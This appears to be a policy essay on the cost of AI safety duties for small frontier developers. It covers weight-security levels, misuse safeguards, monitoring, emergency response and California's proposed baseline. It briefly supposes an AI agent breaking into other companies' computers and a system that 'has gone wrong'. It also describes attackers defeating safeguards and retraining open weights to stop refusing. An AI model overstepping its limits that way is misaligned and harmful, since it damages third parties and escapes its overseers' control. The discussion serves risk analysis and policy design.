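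A cold store operator who uses the template still has to inspect the pipes, train the staff and plan for an emergency. The template saves the cost of analysis that would come out almost the same at every cold store, because ammonia behaves the same way everywhere. It is hard to tell how many accidents the template prevented, since every covered facility could use it from the start and no comparable group lacked access to it.

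The same programme also shows how easily lawmakers can move from support to exemption. The EPA had prepared guidance for propane storage, much of which belongs to small rural dealers. In 1999 Congress exempted propane used as fuel or held for retail sale. The change may have done little harm, because dealers still had to follow fire codes. But they no longer had to work out who lived within reach of an explosion or file a plan that emergency services could read.

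### Cheaper advice for small drug companies

Medicines regulators ask small companies for the same proof as large ones but charge them less. In the United States, a company with fewer than 500 employees, including affiliates, can usually have the fee waived for its first drug application. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year. The company must still run adequate, well-controlled trials to show that the drug works, and these often cost far more than the fee.

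The European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened an office for small companies in 2005. The regulation behind it cut the price of scientific advice by 90% and let small companies pay the application fee after the decision instead of before it. Unusually, it also waived the fee for small companies that had asked for the agency's scientific advice, followed it and still failed to win approval, though they lost their investment in the trials.

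Following a regulator's advice seems to matter more than receiving it. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications for pharmaceutical drugs submitted to the European Medicines Agency* (Regnstrom and colleagues, 2010) examined 188 applications with outcomes between 2004 and 2007, of which 73% succeeded. Asking for advice made no difference on its own, but applicants that had followed the advice on the main features of their trials, such as which outcome to measure and what to compare the drug with, succeeded much more often. Large companies succeeded more often than small ones and were more likely to have followed the advice.

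That pattern arises because cheap advice helps a firm choose the right test, but somebody still has to pay for the test. For example, the regulator may advise a trial with 2,000 patients when a small company can afford only 400. The company then runs the smaller trial and fails, even though the advice was nearly free. A small AI developer in a sandbox would have the same problem, because it would still have to pay its own testers.

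The EMA's guarantee would be easy to copy. The AI Office could agree on a test plan with a small developer, then refund part of the outside evaluator's bill if the developer carried out the plan in full, even if the model did badly. The developer would then have less reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem.

### Unsettled tests and rare disasters

In these fields, most experts accept the tests, and the hazards change slowly. A consultant can measure noise in a bakery with a meter, and the dangerous concentration of ammonia will be the same in ten years. There is no such agreement on tests for frontier AI, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A regulator's advice to an AI developer could therefore be out of date before training finishes, whereas drug companies can usually rely on a regulator's advice throughout years of trials.

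Part of the AI problem is more stable than this suggests, because the steps needed to grow a particular virus don't change when a company releases a new model. Specialists could write a template plan that lists those steps, identifies where novices usually fail, and says what kind of help from an AI model would be dangerous. Small developers could use it for years, much as cold stores use the ammonia plan. The methods for getting a model's best performance at each step, and the judgment about whether its refusals can withstand a determined user, would need revision every few months. Putting these in a separate document with an expiry date would stop developers from relying on an old method because an official template still recommended it.

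Rare accidents make it harder to tell whether support works. Washington State can judge its safety visits by counting injuries because injuries are common. If a typical firm had one accident in a thousand years instead of one a year, the same test would need about 350,000 firms in each group. AI catastrophes should be rarer than that, and only a few dozen companies could cause one. If a support measure weakened a catastrophic-risk duty, governments would get no warning from accident records, so they have to check whether developers still do the tests, and do them well.

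Free visits from advisers would be easier to provide to AI developers than to most businesses because there are so few developers. Such visits reach only a tiny fraction of American workplaces each year. The Code of Practice has 21 signatories, and a team of ten advisers could spend several weeks a year with every small developer among them. Finding ten advisers would be difficult, though, because evaluators are scarce.

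Licensing also affects how much small firms want the help. A British financial start-up or a drug company can't sell its product without approval, so faster approval is valuable to the firm and its investors. The AI Act doesn't require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. A twelve-person company could ignore an offer of free advice and release its model the same day, so it would be harder to persuade to accept American-style consultation, which requires a firm to promise to fix whatever the consultant finds. Computing time or a guaranteed testing date might persuade it to make that promise, because it can't get those by ignoring the regulator.

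## Which duties stay expensive whatever help is given?

Outside help does the least to lower the cost of securing a model against capable thieves. Safeguards against misuse and staff who can handle an emergency also stay expensive, because each developer needs its own and has to maintain them for as long as anyone uses the model. Some small developers won't be able to afford all of this. They could rent security from a larger company, keep their models less capable, release them later, or leave frontier development to others.

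### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model where nobody monitors it and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, proposed a scale of five security levels. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The wording below follows *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

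| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations |

The EU's Code of Practice lets each signatory choose which thieves to defend against, but they must include outside criminals and insiders, so the minimum is roughly SL3. SB 53 imposes no security duty on small frontier developers.

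A small firm can meet the lower levels. Researchers at RAND, who later extended the scale to training methods, think most frontier developers may already take the measures these levels require. They also found that methods are harder to protect than weights, because methods exist in code, documents and conversations as well as on a server. A start-up whose main asset is an efficient way to train models may therefore lose more when an engineer leaves than when a hacker breaks in.

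Staffing is the best available clue to the cost of SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in a 2025 version that the company has since replaced, expected 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Stelling and colleagues called the figure vague, and it also scales badly. It means 200 to 400 people at a company of 4,000, but only about one at a company of twelve, who can't watch the systems at night, vet new staff and test the defences alone.

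Suppose instead that the smallest workable security team has 15 people on $200,000 each, and that equipment and outside testing bring the total to $4 million a year. For the developer with a $150 million budget in the earlier worked example, this would double the assumed compliance cost to $8 million, or 5.3% of the budget, which still probably wouldn't decide whether it enters. For a European laboratory spending $16 million on a model just above 10^25 operations, security alone would add 25%, which could easily be decisive.

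The highest level of security is out of reach for small developers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for stopping an attack backed by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years of work and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the model weights on a network with no outside connections, in buildings constructed to American intelligence standards, and nobody enters the sensitive areas alone. They aim to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, and they doubt that private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without a government's help. The design also assumes that a company uses its best models internally, but a start-up that depends on selling access to a model can't disconnect it from the internet.

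One measure in the draft is much easier for small companies to meet. It limits how fast data can physically leave the part of the system that holds the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 80 seconds to copy at 10 gigabits per second. At one megabit per second it takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. That rate can still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second to customers, plenty for a small business. The limit protects smaller models less because they take less time to copy, while a model ten times larger would take three months.

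*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks securing model weights against the best attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. So far, the public record gives small developers little reason to pay for that protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of weights by December 2025. But thefts can stay secret, and the companies with the weakest defences are the least likely to detect one.

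### Safeguards, monitoring and emergencies

A developer whose model could help somebody make a weapon also has to stop its own customers from using it that way. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said this required several layers of defence, tests by people trying to get past them, quick repairs when somebody succeeded, and regular checks that the whole system still worked. Shared tests can show a small developer that its safeguards failed, but its own engineers have to repair them, and do so again when attackers find another way in.

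Monitoring costs a small firm less than people often assume, because much of the work grows with the number of users. Suppose an automatic filter wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, and a person needs five minutes to check each flagged conversation. A company with 10 million conversations a day would need more than 100 reviewers every day, while one with 20,000 would have 20 to check, which would take 100 minutes.

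The small company learns about new attacks slowly because it handles fewer conversations. If one conversation in a million contains a new method of defeating the safeguards, the large company sees ten examples a day and the small one sees one every 50 days. Developers could help each other by sharing descriptions of attacks, but a fix that works on one model may fail on another.

Releasing a model's weights publicly removes the cost of monitoring and leaves nothing to steal, but it also gives up safeguards. Anthropic noted that its tests of resistance to misuse might be impossible to pass after such a release, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Many small developers publish their weights, so they have to determine whether a model is dangerous before release, because they can't correct a mistake afterward.

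Emergency response is the duty least suited to a tiny company. Keeping one qualified person awake and at work around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or five employees after allowing for holidays and illness. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year and make up five of the company's twelve people. Two engineers who take turns carrying a phone cost far less and can probably meet the Code's reporting deadlines, but they may be too slow to contain a model that is breaking into other companies' computers. Commercial security firms sell emergency help with ordinary break-ins, but few people have investigated an attack by an AI agent.

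### What a firm can do if it can't pay

#### Hosting with a larger company

A small developer can keep its weights on the servers of a large cloud company, which already has guards, vetted staff and engineers watching for intruders. This is the only way for a small firm to get stronger security without building it from scratch. Under Article 55 the developer is still responsible, so it has to check what the host does. Anthropic's policy likewise required its models to meet the company's own criteria on a partner's systems.

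The main danger is that a small developer comes to depend on its cloud host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, and all three either build competing models or own stakes in companies that do. A host can see how fast a customer is growing, raise its prices, or end the contract at a bad moment. A long notice period and a right to move the model weights elsewhere would limit the damage, as would barring the host's security staff from sharing customer information with its AI researchers.

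Encryption can't yet replace trust in the host. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that keep a model secret from the machine they sit in. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected area of the machine's main processor, and that chip makers don't try to defend against physical attacks. The company that owns the building could therefore still get the weights if it were determined to. Hosting also puts many developers' models in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all.

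#### Duties that grow with the model's abilities

Rules can also tie the most expensive duties to what a model can do. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the stronger safeguards applied once a model could significantly help people with a basic science education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had to run a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable", for example after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in methods. If it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as if it were above it.

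The rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer matters most for small developers. A company that tests its own model has a reason to find little, because a dangerous result is expensive. Under this rule, sloppy testing leads to more duties, not fewer. But a firm that can't afford good tests may have to pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

Phasing in security duties delays their cost without spreading it out. A small developer that catches up with the frontier would need a security team, a monitoring system and emergency staff, perhaps all in the same month. Secure buildings and hardware take years to arrange. A warning threshold set well below the dangerous level would give the firm time to find a secure host or raise money. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state to base its thresholds on a policy's goals and to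 be ready to replace the metric itself when technology changes.

#### Releasing later

Delaying a model's release gives a firm time to build safeguards and sometimes makes the duties cheaper. For example, the Code's security commitment no longer applies once anybody can download a more capable model. But a model is worth stealing from the day training ends, so a delay postpones the cost of safeguards and monitoring but not the cost of security. The firm also has to pay salaries while it waits, and its model loses value.

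A limited release is often the better version of this option. A firm with 20 business customers can check each one by phone, learn what they use the model for, and cut any of them off within hours. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't do that for every user. Even with a limited release, though, a stranger who steals a customer's password gets the same access.

#### Staying out

A firm that adapts somebody else's model instead of training its own avoids most of the duties and can still build a good business on a specialised product. But its supplier may be a rival that controls the price, the terms of use and when the model is withdrawn. If a firm can't protect a model that could help kill thousands of people, a rule that keeps it from building one is working as intended. How much society loses depends on how valuable another developer at the frontier would have been.

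### The argument for keeping entry open

People who want more developers at the frontier are often worried about power. If three or four companies control the most capable AI, their executives decide who may use it and on what terms, and governments come to depend on them. New entrants are supposed to change that, but the argument is weak for small firms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. A newcomer with a $150 million budget is no counterweight to that, especially if its model runs on Google's servers. Small companies do sometimes grow, however, as Anthropic has since it was a start-up in 2021.

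The second argument for entry is that it improves scrutiny. With more developers, more people outside the market leader understand advanced models and can check a rival's claims, and an evaluator with many possible clients can risk annoying one of them. The investigators of the OpenAI agents had to rely on an OpenAI model to read the evidence, and a strong second or third supplier would remove that kind of dependence. But this takes only a few good competitors, and a tenth would add much less.

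New entrants may also bring innovation, including in safety, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers evidence on both sides. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and the best grade, a C+, went to Anthropic, a much younger company than Google or Meta. The three that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023. Part of that gap reflects how much a company publishes, since none of those three returned the institute's questionnaire. Even so, the grades are hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers are inherently more careful, so the value of entry depends on how good the entrant is.

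### The argument that entry raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

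A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the teams hate losing to one another.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It prefers this to losing whenever

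s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

A leader with a lead of Δ can't choose a safety level above Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity, without being overtaken. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster. The lead averages μ/(n + 1) with n teams, so adding teams shrinks it. The table gives the resulting average chance of avoiding disaster at full enmity.

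| Teams | Skill matters as much as safety (μ = 1) | Skill matters five times as much (μ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 81% |
| 3 | 25% | 74% |
| 5 | 17% | 61% |
| 10 | 9% | 42% |

The pattern is more useful than the absolute numbers, which mean little because the model has a single race with a single winner, while real companies release one AI model after another. In this version only the two best teams matter, so an entrant that trails both changes nothing. Entry is dangerous when the newcomer is good enough to challenge the leader, which is also when it would most dilute the leader's power. Halving the enmity raises the chance that five equally matched teams (μ = 1) avoid disaster from 17% to 33%.

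There is decent evidence that today's leading AI developers are racing. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone near a danger line, in some cases adding conditions about what competitors do. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down by itself. Because these companies are already racing, it is hard to know how much one more competitor would add.

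A slight extension of the model also shows why exemption and support affect a race differently. Suppose one team leads by 0.1 at full enmity, and a law imposes a minimum safety level of 0.6 on both teams. The second team can't go below the minimum, so the leader can win with 0.7. If the law exempts the second team, the leader must still stay at 0.6 or above, and the exempt team wins with a safety level just under 0.5, which is a less safe outcome. Exempting a firm far behind would have had no effect.

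Each new developer also adds a place where something can go wrong. Suppose that each of three large developers has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. Adding five small developers with a 10% chance each raises it to 44%. If those five had the same 2% risk as the large developers, it would be 15%. Better security would therefore remove most of the added risk, but security is the duty that support measures help with least.

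That sum includes only models with dangerous abilities, and those abilities spread anyway. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how the cost of copying a capability falls after somebody first demonstrates it, so that more and more actors find it worth acquiring. If others can soon reproduce a small developer's model cheaply, guarding it delays their access to its abilities by a few months. That delay is worth the expense if defenders use it, for example to patch software that the model can break into.

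### The best case for exemption

The California legislature adopted a version of exemption in SB 53, and David Sacks's warning about a lower compute threshold rests on the same concern for small firms. The limits of the support on offer make the case for exemption look better. A start-up could reasonably think that governments have been less prompt in providing help than in imposing duties. CalCompute has no budget, the EU's simplified documentation form has no deadline, and most countries have until August 2027 to open a sandbox.

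Applying for help also takes time. If each application takes a founder three weeks, applying for a sandbox place, computing time and a subsidised evaluation takes nine weeks, and all three may be rejected. None of these kinds of help would pay for security, which may be the largest cost. An exemption is immediate and certain, it needs no application, and a firm behind the frontier adds little risk by using it.

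To deal with late templates, a legislature could start a reporting duty six months after the regulator publishes the template, while still requiring the test itself before release. Underfunding is a political choice, and a fairly cheap one to reverse. On the earlier assumptions, building one shared virus evaluation and running it on ten small developers' models would cost €2.25 million. A legislature that won't spend that much can't honestly offer "support instead of exemption".

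Developers would spend less effort applying for help if the regulator offered it first. When a developer notifies the Commission that a model has passed 10^25 operations, the AI Office could reply with an offer of computing time and a testing date.

The claim that firms behind the frontier add little risk is mostly right, but it supports an exemption based on what a model can do, whereas SB 53 bases its lighter treatment on revenue. None of these replies addresses the cost of security, so a small developer at the frontier still has to find a host or a rich investor.

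### California's proposed baseline for everyone

California may soon drop size thresholds altogether. On 18 November 2026 the governor published recommendations for the state to set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Companies would need independent testing and a verified plan for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Johnson, it could use that power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

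These are proposals, and a bill may well narrow them. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which commissioned the work in September, raised the idea of on-site assessors only for "large frontier developers". The November announcement doesn't limit the baseline standards to those developers. Read literally, it covers a thirty-person firm that sells hiring software as well as OpenAI.

The cost would depend on how much testing the baseline includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that its lightest level of outside assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. For a developer with $20 million in sales, the lightest level would cost 1.5–3% of revenue, before any surcharge for CalCompute. A hiring-software firm with $3 million in sales would pay 10–20% of revenue to test for dangers its product almost certainly doesn't have.

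A shutdown plan would be cheaper, since a twelve-person company that runs its model on one rented cluster can switch it off in minutes, faster than a company that serves the same model from dozens of data centres. But a developer that has published its weights can't shut the model down, because copies are on other people's computers. Unless legislators wrote an exception, a universal shutdown duty would effectively ban the release of open models, which would hurt small developers more than any testing fee.

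Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes safety advocates who welcomed the package, from Citizen Safe AI, LawAI and the Secure AI Project. It also quotes AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside auditing, which the package would put in greater demand. The quotations come from the governor's office, which had no reason to collect complaints, so they don't show what start-ups think.

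The advice California has already received points to a narrower design. Ziosi and colleagues, writing eight days before the announcement, treated the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape the state's policy for years. Another RAND team, studying how governments could enforce AI security, named proportionality as a guiding principle, and one of its enforcement models applies compulsory standards only to high-risk developers. California could keep a universal baseline but limit it to a ban on false safety claims and a duty to report serious incidents, then add testing and security duties as a model's abilities grow.

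The timetable could also hurt small firms. The September order brought forward the deadline for the rules on independent verification organisations from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The agency must then receive and judge applications. Meanwhile, Governor-elect Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. If compulsory testing took effect before the agency had designated enough assessors, large developers would probably book them first, and a small developer could break the law simply because it could not get an assessor in time.
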